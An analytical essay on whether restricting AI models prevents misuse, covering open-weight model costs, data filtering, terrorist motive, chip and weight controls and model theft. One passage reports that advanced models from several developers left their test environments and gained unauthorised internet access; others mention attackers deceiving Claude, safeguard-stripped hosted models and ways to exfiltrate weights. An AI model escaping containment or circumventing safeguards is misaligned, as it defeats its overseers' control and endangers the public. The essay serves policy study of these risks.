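Hardware requirements slow an attacker down. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. IT之家 puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Even the compressed version is far too large for a home computer, since just holding it in memory would take 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. An organised group could rent these chips, but a novice would probably struggle to set them up.

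*Guardrails Under Test* argues that a model's size makes it harder to run but does not make it safe, because one person who can run a large model can sell access to everyone else. The main fear described in the article is a hosted service that offers a top model with its safeguards removed and operates from a country that tolerates it. Investigators could look for the service's customers and payments, but those customers would need no more skill than the people who bought access to Claude from a reseller.

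Open-weight models are already cheap to run through ordinary hosted services. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. For example, if K3's true success rate were 10% and its attempts were independent, it would have a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten tries.

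Running a model as an agent, so that it can use tools and keep working for hours, also takes skill. AISI cannot tell whether the open-weight models stalled on its network because they lacked hacking ability or because they could not keep to a long plan. If planning was the problem, a person supervising the model closely might get it past the obstacle. But newer models need less supervision. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions, Moonshot's K3 was below average at running commands reliably, and its newer K3.1 Pro was well above average.

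### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that can't control a model after release can try to make it less dangerous beforehand. Training the model to refuse harmful requests leaves the underlying knowledge in place. If the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model should never learn it, so an attacker has less to recover.

According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept the model's general programming skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

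The reduction is larger than it looks because it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required six independent tasks of this kind, the chance of completing all of them would fall from 55% to 28%. Even so, the filtered model outperformed its predecessor. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts the filtered model only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark.

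Filtering training data may work poorly for hacking because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which developers want the model to learn. A model that understands software well can work out a good deal about how to break it. Knowledge of dangerous biological agents is more specialised, so a developer might be able to remove it with less damage to the rest of the model. An attacker could still supply some of the missing material, and people with the weights can train the model further.

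Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whether a model passes this marginal-risk test again depends on the baseline. K3.1 Pro passes if the frontier includes closed models, since GPT-6 Astra and the best Claude models all beat it on ExploitBench. But most attackers cannot freely use those models. Another open-weight model in the same table, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4%, 20 points below K3.1 Pro, so the release may well have given attackers capabilities they did not already have.

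Moonshot's internal test gives the opposite result. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, also an open-weight model, scored 85.7% on it, more than the filtered K3.1 Pro but less than the unfiltered version. By that measure, filtering kept Moonshot from setting a new record among open-weight models. But an attacker put off by the filtering could have used V4.1 Flash, which did better on the test, and this limits what one careful developer can achieve alone.

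### Finding people and steering drones

Conventional weapons and surveillance also depend on scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares several Claude models with Kimi K3 on tasks in both areas, and with GLM-5.2 on some of them.

In the surveillance tests, the models worked out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, where someone had taken a photograph, and, from a week of people's posts, where they lived. In the weapons tests, they wrote software for a simulated drone and improved it after each flight. The table compares K3 with Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, and with whichever Claude model did best.

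| Task | Best Claude model | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph (median error) | 37 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locating a home from posts (median error) | 20 km | 31 km | 26 km |
| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Hitting a car moving at road speed | 47% | 0% | 1.6% |

Open-weight models are much closer to the best closed ones at finding people than at guiding drones. Even GLM-5.2 was off by only 31 km when locating homes from posts, and K3 matched the best models at linking accounts unless the people had taken care to hide. Anthropic argues that people are protected from being traced largely because an analyst's time is expensive. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read the 37,000 or so words in a typical account-linking task, while Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes. If open-weight models can do most of this work,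 restrictions on closed models do little to protect a dissident from a government that already has the data.

K3 did better at dropping a simulated payload than at steering a drone into a car. When the target moved slowly, 53% of K3's flights came within five metres of it, compared with 77% for the best Claude model. When the testers jammed or falsified the satellite signal, K3's drone ended up well over a hundred metres from its destination.

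Anthropic considers these scores a lower bound, because the models worked alone, without the internet or a human partner to correct their mistakes. But the tests were easier than reality in some respects, because the drones, weather and camera images were simulated and the accounts in the linking test belonged to invented people. None of the tests measured uplift directly. Anthropic accepts that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will still constrain many groups. It competes with the developers of the open-weight models it tested, although it reports that its own models did better on nearly every dangerous task.

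The comparison with Sonnet 5 is the most relevant to premise 3. K3 was about as good as Sonnet 5 at locating photographs and better at the other three tasks in the table. According to Anthropic's September report, Sonnet is one of the types of Claude model that people have misused. For tasks like these, a group banned from Sonnet 5 might lose little by switching to K3, provided it could get the necessary hardware.

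### Has misuse risen?

If access restrictions are the main barrier to a kind of misuse, that misuse should increase once an equally capable model is free to download. If it does not, something else was probably holding attackers back, such as the difficulty of the practical work or a lack of motive.

The public record is too thin to test this properly. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 real plots and attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The total does not show how many of these cases involved open-weight models, or how many attacks would have failed without AI.

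Most of the detailed cases involve closed models. The attackers in Anthropic's September report deceived Claude, stole other people's keys or disguised their location, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model. This suggests they found open-weight models worse or harder to run. But attackers who preferred those models would not appear in Anthropic's records unless they also used Claude.

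Two weapons cases in the report involved local models as well as Claude. A researcher in China, whom Anthropic links to military research institutions, built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and connected it to a model on an internal network. A small team in Russia used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones, each carrying a small language model that could choose targets and order a detonation without a human decision. Anthropic's bans ended their known access to Claude but could not disable the models on the internal network or in the drones. Both had still relied on Claude for much of the programming, so the local models had not replaced the closed one.

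It is also too early to expect a clear change. Moonshot published K3's weights in the last week of July, a month before the period covered by Anthropic's report ended, and didn't publish K3.1 Pro's until November. An attacker needs time to set up such a model, and investigators need longer to find out what the attacker used. CFG warned in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models should not be taken as evidence of safety. The warning is reasonable, but if such misuse were still absent years after open-weight models had matched today's restricted ones, that would count against the claim about access.

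Better evidence would have to come from outside the AI companies. Police could record which models they find on seized computers, and firms that investigate cyberattacks could look for signs of a particular model in the attacker's code. An increase in attacks after a major open-weight release would be hard to interpret, because closed models are also improving. A change in which tools attackers of similar skill use would be more informative.

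*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., Harvard Belfer Center, 15 October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Publishing predictions in advance is useful because almost any account of an attack's causes can be made to sound obvious afterwards.

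Including distributors matters for open-weight models because, once the weights are public, the sites that host the files and the companies that run the model for customers are among the few businesses that can still restrict its use. *Guardrails Under Test* likewise recommends extending legal obligations to companies that run models for others. Such rules could make a model stripped of its safeguards harder for a novice to find and use, but would do little to stop an organised group that already had a copy and its own hardware.

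## Motive as a barrier

Anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model, but very few people would want to use one to kill strangers. Premise 4 is that enough people would attack if they could, even though they are a small minority. If that premise is false, serious attacks are rare mainly because hardly anyone wants to commit them, and access restrictions and technical difficulty prevent fewer attacks than they seem to.

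Someone who sets out to cause mass death with a model's help needs more than anger. They have to want to kill many people without caring much who they are, keep working for months, and accept a high risk of prison or death. Many people meet one of these conditions, but nobody knows how many meet all three.

### Easy ways to kill that few people use

Hundreds of millions of people could drive a car into a crowd tomorrow without any special knowledge, but almost none do. Since the attack involves hardly any technical difficulty and requires no help that a company could withhold, the remaining explanations are that people don't want to do it or fear what would happen to them afterwards.

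Someone who sees no point in killing ten people might still be drawn to a weapon that could kill a million, so there could be more would-be mass killers than the rarity of simple attacks suggests. But if there were a great many, it would be strange if none of them ever tried anything smaller.

Biologists have much of the skill needed to cause harm with biology, but they rarely misuse it. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* records a discussion among scientists from more than 30 Swiss institutes, only one of whom had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Most considered the risk very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. One argument was that many of the tools had existed for years, but research had been connected with only one large-scale misuse, the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001.

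*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that many people or groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The small number of past attacks fits both explanations. The car comparison is more informative because it shows what people do when an attack is already easy.

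### Why terrorist groups keep to guns and bombs

Terrorist groups have already decided to kill, so their choice of weapon shows what else holds them back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. It describes most groups as conservative in their methods. An untested weapon that fails wastes scarce money and people, embarrasses the group and may expose its members. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

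Part of this caution comes from technical difficulty. If a model made an unfamiliar weapon cheap and reliable, groups would have less reason to avoid it, but they would still have a political reason to avoid a contagious disease. CSIS points out that even the Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect, and that groups willing to kill many civilians usually want a symbolic or political effect.

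The two main jihadist movements also differ in patience. NDTV's *Al-Qaida And ISIS Are Using AI Very Differently. Here's How* reports that the Islamic State seeks immediate effect, while al-Qaida thinks in decades and is more cautious about AI. A slow laboratory project would suit the Islamic State badly and al-Qaida's timetable better, but al-Qaida is also slower to adopt new tools.

None of this restrains people who have no supporters to lose. CSIS considers cults and nihilistic individuals the bigger biological danger, and notes that the FBI now has a category for people whose violence comes mainly from hatred of society and a desire for its collapse. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, mention efilism, an extreme philosophy that calls for an end to all life to prevent suffering. Its followers have carried out mass shootings. They presumably had the motive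 for something far worse but lacked either the means or the patience.

### What planning gives away

The longer a plot takes, the more time the police have to discover it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of doing so each month. A plot that takes a year has a 46% chance of being discovered, while one that takes three months has a 14% chance. An AI model that cut the work from a year to three months would make arrest much less likely, even if it did nothing to hide the plotters.

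Experiments also increase the risk of exposure, which CSIS gives as another reason groups avoid them. Broekaert and Clarke describe a related trade-off from Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorists' Dilemma*. Plotters who spend time on secrecy have less time for the attack, and every message between them could give the police a lead. A chatbot may ease this trade-off by reducing the need to contact an experienced bomb-maker.

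A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps a record of conversations. In April 2025, Austrian authorities arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in Vienna on suspicion of planning attacks on the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Investigators found ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. The case shows how a conversation can expose someone, and how hard it is to count would-be attackers, since nobody can tell whether he would have acted.

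Chat records protect people only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI had flagged chats by the person who committed a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026, but Broekaert and Clarke say the company failed to respond appropriately. One user of an Islamic State chat server recommended running open-weight models on a private computer because his questions would not go to a company that "may report you to the feds". Publishing a model's weights therefore weakens deterrence as well as access restrictions.

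### Help for people who already want to kill

Most terrorism researchers writing in 2026 expect AI to make existing kinds of terrorism somewhat more effective. CSIS expects AI mainly to affect propaganda, recruitment, fraud and support for operations, and to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent. CSIS notes that untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and thinks AI cannot remove those limits.

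Broekaert and Clarke, who monitor the Islamic State's online channels, mostly found supporters using AI to make images and translate texts. Supporters also discussed explosives and code for drones, but Broekaert and Clarke saw more talk than working results. In June 2025 the group's Afghan branch declared in its magazine that using AI was a personal religious duty, then withdrew the ruling. The magazine's suggested uses for a chatbot included generating ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke still regard an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack as a "Gray Swan", an unlikely but foreseeable event.

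Interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, suggest more serious military use. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the researcher who conducted them reports that the group used leading AI systems to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier and study failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." The interviews show that an organised group with plenty of motive looked for technical help and found it useful. They cannot establish how many more people died as a result, because they rely on former members' recollections and include no comparison with similar fighters who had no AI. The researcher does not think these uses have reached the level of catastrophe that AI companies warn about.

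Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense) that AI companies focus too much on weapons of mass destruction when more effective conventional attacks are likelier. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which by his count killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. This overstates the role of information, because by his own account both groups had written instructions, and the Oklahoma City bombers also had military training.

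Plans for conventional attacks already seem easy to get. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. Many millions of people use these chatbots, but Tech Against Terrorism has counted only a little over 30 real plots and attacks with AI help. Even if the true number is many times higher, most people are not held back from attacks by the lack of a plan.

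### Amodei's argument about skill and malice

Amodei accepts that a lack of motive has protected people, but thinks this protection depends on who has the skill. He argues that people with more ability to cause mass harm may even tend to have less motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person rarely wants to kill huge numbers of people. A disturbed loner may want to, and can commit a school shooting, but probably can't make a biological weapon.

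A sufficiently capable model would break this link by giving the loner the virologist's skill without the years of study and work that make a skilled person unlikely to want to misuse it. If Amodei is right, we cannot infer from the good behaviour of today's biologists what would happen if everyone had their abilities.

Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against the argument. He replies that if an attack requires great ability, only people who have it can succeed, whatever the motives of everyone else. Suppose that one in a million unskilled people wants to release a plague, but only one in ten million skilled people does. If only skilled people can do it, every successful attacker will be skilled, even though skilled people are ten times less likely to want to attack. Amodei predicts that if models removed the need for ability, a substantial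 number of less able people would start to carry out such attacks, as they already carry out school shootings.

His reply works for attacks that are hard to carry out. It works less well for terrorism as a whole, because most attacks use guns and bombs, and people can fire a gun without higher education. Groups may prefer educated recruits, or educated people may be more drawn to political causes. In either case, educated people are not clearly less willing to kill.

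Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* argues that fears of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after 2001 were largely hype, since terrorists only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. But it expects that terrorists, because they are often well educated, will now probably be able to create pathogens with AI and synthetic biology. On this account, an AI model only has to supply what a trained and motivated person still lacks, which is a smaller task than turning a loner into a virologist.

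The best objection, in Amodei's view, is that bad actors may not use AI's help even when it is available. A biological attack might infect the attacker, its victims are hard to choose, and it doesn't satisfy the military fantasies of many violent people. It may also take more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". He replies that motives can change, and that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will put in a great deal of time and effort. The wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". He adds that advances in biology may eventually allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a new motive.

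### Attackers who had the skill

Amodei's main examples of skilled individual attackers are Theodore Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. His case shows that a gifted and patient person can want to kill. But his mathematics had little to do with the bombs he made, so his case is weak evidence about whether a lack of expertise prevents such attacks.

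Ivins is a closer test because he was a biodefence researcher who, in Amodei's words, "seems to have orchestrated" the anthrax attacks of 2001. The letters killed five people. Someone with his training could presumably have tried to kill many more, which suggests that even a skilled person willing to murder may not want mass death. Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death but could not make its biological weapons work, even with a member trained in virology.

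These cases support Amodei's claim that the skill and the wish to kill on a mass scale seldom occur in the same person. They are too few to show whether the two are negatively correlated or rare but unrelated. If they are unrelated, giving everyone the skill would add attackers in proportion to the number of people who gained it, and if they are negatively correlated, it would add more. Researchers cannot test either possibility by studying past attackers, because unskilled people who would have released a plague if they could left no record of that wish.

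The number of school shooters is a poor estimate of how many people would try to start an epidemic, though it is the nearest substitute, since school shootings require little ability. A shooter can choose the victims and act within minutes of arriving, whereas a biological attacker would have to work for months towards an outcome that nobody could control.

### Attempts multiplied by the chance of success

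The earlier formula gave p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. If there are N attempts a year, each with probability p of success, the expected number of successes a year is N × p. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a model raises p tenfold.

| Attempts a year (N) | Chance of success (p) | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
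| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | over 99.9% |

Suppose a model raises each attempt's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. With one attempt a year, the average wait for a success falls from a thousand years to a hundred, which the public would hardly notice. With a thousand attempts a year, the same change raises the average number of successes from one a year to ten, which the public could not miss.

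How much either change matters also depends on how much harm each successful attempt does. If each success kills ten people, the rise in p adds about one death every 11 years when N is 1, and 90 deaths a year when N is 1,000. If each success kills a million people, the rise adds an average of 9,000 deaths a year even when N is 1. Brobst and Amodei can therefore both be right. Conventional terrorism involves many attempts that each do limited harm, so small improvements in competence add up. A biological catastrophe could be worth great effort to prevent even if almost nobody ever tries to cause one.

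So far N has stayed fixed, but easier means could raise it too. Some people who want to attack don't try because they expect to fail. Suppose that the rise in p from 0.1% to 1% also increased attempts from one a year to 20. Expected successes would rise from 0.001 a year to 0.2, a factor of 200, with the better odds per attempt accounting for only a factor of ten. The 19 newcomers would probably be less capable than the original attacker. If each had only a 0.2% chance while the original attacker had 1%, expected successes would be 0.048 a year, still 48 times the original figure. An uplift trial cannot detect this effect because researchers recruit the participants, who never have to decide whether to attack.

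Amodei's case depends on adding up small chances "across millions of people and a few years of time". Suppose that ten million people could get a model capable of guiding them through a biological attack, that one in ten million of them tried each year, and that each attempt had a 10% chance of success. Over five years there would be five attempts and a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. If only one in a billion tried each year, that chance would be about 0.5%. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these two rates, and a trial that perfectly measured the chance of an attempt succeeding would not provide it.

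N can also change without any new technology. Amodei notes that killers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, though no invention explains the shift. He thinks biological attacks probably won't begin as soon as they become widely possible. Attempts could stay close to zero for years and then rise quickly once one attack attracts enough attention.

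## Whether model weights can be guarded like fissile material

If attempts can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, a restriction on models helps only if it still works when the attempts come. The developer of a closed model must therefore keep others from getting the weights for that whole time. Governments have tried to do the same with highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1945, and many people treat their efforts as an example for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear field. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* reports that Amodei has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI.

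### Weights, uranium and chips compared

The table compares fissile material with model weights and with the specialised chips that train and run models.

| | Fissile material | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first unit | Very high | Very high for a frontier model | Very high, because it takes an advanced factory |
| Cost of another unit | High | Almost nothing | Substantial |
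| Detecting a loss | The remaining stock weighs too little | The original is still there | A chip is missing from the inventory |
| Legitimate users | Few | Few need a closed model's weights, though millions use the model | Many companies, universities and cloud customers |
| Reversing a loss | Possible if police find the material | Nobody can confirm that every copy has gone | Possible if police find the chips, which also become outdated |

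Model weights most resemble fissile material in the high cost of producing the first unit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues explicitly for AI non-proliferation, meaning keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorist groups and small pariah states. It puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP and notes that leading AI companies spend most of their money on computing. A small group could not afford to produce either fissile material or a leading model's weights from scratch.

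After the first unit, model weights stop resembling fissile material because they can be copied. For the imaginary country in the Nth Country Experiment, running the plants would have cost $1–2 million per weapon at 1960s prices, whereas a second copy of a model needs only storage space. A thief who takes one copy of the weights can therefore supply everyone who wants them, while enough stolen uranium for one bomb makes only one bomb.

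Theft of weights is also harder to notice. Inspectors measure nuclear material before and after a shipment, so they can spot a shortfall. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so the developer has to catch the thief in the act or recognise the model later when someone else is running it. Even open transfers differ in this way. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that helping another country build a nuclear programme means moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, which other governments can notice fairly easily.

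Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear controls benefit from a clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, whereas the same AI model may help one person find a drug and another make a nerve agent. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the nuclear line lay, and that governments settled it by negotiation. Governments could presumably negotiate lines for AI too, but while an inspector can measure uranium enrichment, no comparable measurement shows what a model's user intends.

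Millions of people use closed models without holding the weights, just as millions of households use nuclear electricity without handling the fuel. Only the developer's staff and the companies that host the model need access to the weights, so the number of legitimate users is less of an obstacle to guarding them than it first appears. But access stays this limited only as long as every developer of a sufficiently capable model chooses to keep its weights closed. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing such a capability to the public.

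### Chips as the closer match

Chips share more with uranium than weights do, because every chip has to be manufactured. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers), Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear framework but accept that computing power is the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single manufacturer, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design.

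Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. Satellite images would reveal undeclared centres. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and disable itself if it had crossed a forbidden border.

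They conclude that export controls on chips substantially limit what rogue actors can do. They base this on a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. The correlation is good evidence that building the best model takes a great deal of computing power, but weaker evidence that export controls limit terrorists, because a model from two years ago may be good enough for their purpose.

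In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates controls on the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from controls on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed capability gets cheaper. By her account, a task that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

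Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb required less and less uranium, enriched to lower and lower levels. Governments could at first track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Toner says nuclear technology has fortunately not developed this way. That is true of the material requirements, but Kemp's history of the centrifuge suggests that enrichment machinery did become easier for states to build.

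A simple calculation shows how falling costs limit what chip controls can do. Suppose a capability costs C to train when a developer first reaches it, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. Someone with a budget of B can afford to train an equivalent model after T years:

T = ln(C / B) / ln(r)

If C is $1 billion and r is 3 (both invented figures), a terrorist group with $1 million would have to wait 6.3 years to train the model itself. A company with $300 million would wait 1.1 years, and if it then published the weights, the terrorists would have them too. Their wait therefore depends mainly on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish. Chip controls that doubled that developer's costs would add about seven and a half months to the wait. This is consistent with Horowitz and Kahn's view that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up but cannot lock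 a technology down.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Toner notes that a frontier training cluster may contain hundreds of thousands of leading chips, whereas 18 would be enough to hold the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory. If a tracking system accounted for 99.9% of a million chips, the missing thousand would be too few to train a frontier model but could hold 55 copies of K3.1 Pro. A satellite would not pick out a room with 18 chips, and an organised group could rent the chips legally. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the location check to be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which can show which country a chip is in but not who is using it.

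Smugglers already get around the chip controls. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. They also expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable chips eventually, and note that more efficient designs can improve a model without more computing power. Toner still finds chip controls promising for frontier purposes, such as limiting how many companies or states can build the largest clusters. But chips are a much weaker barrier for someone who already has the weights than uranium is for someone who already has a bomb design.

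### How well the nuclear controls worked

Non-proliferation has not reliably kept the bomb from those who wanted it, which makes it a less attractive model for guarding weights. A September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which Digi24 and the Azerbaijani site Minval report at length, argues that admirers of the nuclear system give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under intense American pressure, backed by security guarantees and threats to withdraw military support. Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs after becoming democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to resist outside pressure and built the bomb.

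Hendrycks and colleagues aim their non-proliferation measures at terrorists and small pariah states, and expect great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. But North Korea is such a pariah state, and nuclear controls did not stop it from building a bomb. The record with terrorists is better, since no known group has obtained enough material for a bomb. It is hard to know how much the controls contributed to this, because terrorists also lacked skill and most never tried.

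Horowitz and Kahn argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. That may be right about power between states, but it applies less to misuse. A terrorist who wants help with one particular attack faces something closer to a threshold, because a model either gets the attacker past the obstacle or doesn't. Horowitz and Kahn's stronger argument is that an export cartel works only when its members control something nobody can get elsewhere.

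Nuclear controls also involved decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which argues that enforcement worked to some extent only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Governments accepted these burdens after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Foreign Affairs article argues that AI has had no comparable shock, and that this year's incidents, in which advanced models left their test environments, are too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure for decades.

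Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests an agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would allow only states with adequate domestic regulation to hold powerful chips. This could reduce the number of countries where a reckless company might train and publish a dangerous model, but it would not restrict weights that are already public.

### Stealing the weights

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose them to hackers or its own staff. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that spying on AI projects at most companies takes only a previously unknown flaw in the workplace messaging service Slack or in an iPhone. This is their judgement, with no test to support it, and reading a company's messages is easier than copying its model weights. They consider known software flaws easier to deal with than disloyal insiders, employees who leak for ideological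 reasons, and the conflict between security and productivity.

The size of a model's weights gives its developer some protection against theft. A thief who could send out one gigabit a second would need about 12 hours to copy a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the computers storing the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 52 days, which would give the security team far longer to notice it. Compressing the files to a quarter of their size would cut this to 13 days, and an insider who could attach a storage drive would avoid the limit.

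Encryption could make a stolen copy of a model's weights useless. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, cryptographic locks that prevent anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wants to find an equivalent for AI. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chips already include confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. A developer might use such features to make its weights run only on approved chips. The lock would fail if an insider could remove it or take an unencrypted copy.

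OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported this year that advanced models left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to the Foreign Affairs article. These incidents show that the barriers around the models had flaws that their developers missed. The weights did not necessarily escape, because a model can act on the internet while its weights stay on the developer's computers. But models that are good at finding such flaws may also help thieves steal weights, though developers can use them to check their own defences first.

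*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a deterrence plan and a non-proliferation plan that are in tension. The deterrence plan assumes that rival states can get inside one another's AI projects, for example by using insiders or hackers to corrupt a model's weights. An intruder who can alter the weights may well be able to copy them, yet the non-proliferation plan requires them to be secure. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that security can stop a terrorist without stopping a major intelligence agency. But if a state stole the weights, outsiders would have to rely on that state to guard them, and a single leak would make them public.

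Most terrorist groups would have little reason to attempt such a theft. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so an organised group might find it easier to wait for them to catch up. Theft is more attractive to a state or a rival company that wants the lead immediately. For everyone else, the main danger is that the thief publishes the weights, which would end the delay early.

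### What to do with the delay

Toner wants to use the delay, which she and AISI call an adaptation buffer, to prepare. She supports lengthening it with better forecasting, which starts it earlier, and by keeping the newest models private for a while, which ends it later. She objects to treating restriction as a permanent solution. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as doing this, but suspects that many other advocates of non-proliferation really want a delay of a year or two.

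In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They see it as a complement to restrictions, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Toner's suggestions for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. How much the delay helps depends on how fast owners repair their machines. Suppose a restricted model reveals a flaw in 100,000 machines, and owners repair half of the still-vulnerable machines every three months. After six months 25,000 would still be vulnerable, and after a year about 6,000. If owners took a year to repair the first half, about 71,000 would still be vulnerable after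 six months.

Some people think defenders with the newest model will always be able to beat attackers with an older one. Toner partly accepts this in some cases. But a hospital gains nothing from a better model if it has no staff to use it, and a vaccine designed by a model still needs trials and factories.

For biology, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, screening access to key materials and services, and investing in broad treatments such as a universal flu vaccine. She also wants facilities that can quickly scale up production of a new vaccine. A government could buy masks within a short buffer, but new vaccines and factories would probably take years. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks and attackers who don't use AI, so the money would not be wasted if the AI threat turned out to be small.

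In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The Active Site results suggest that the difficulty of the laboratory work may have given governments more time than she feared.

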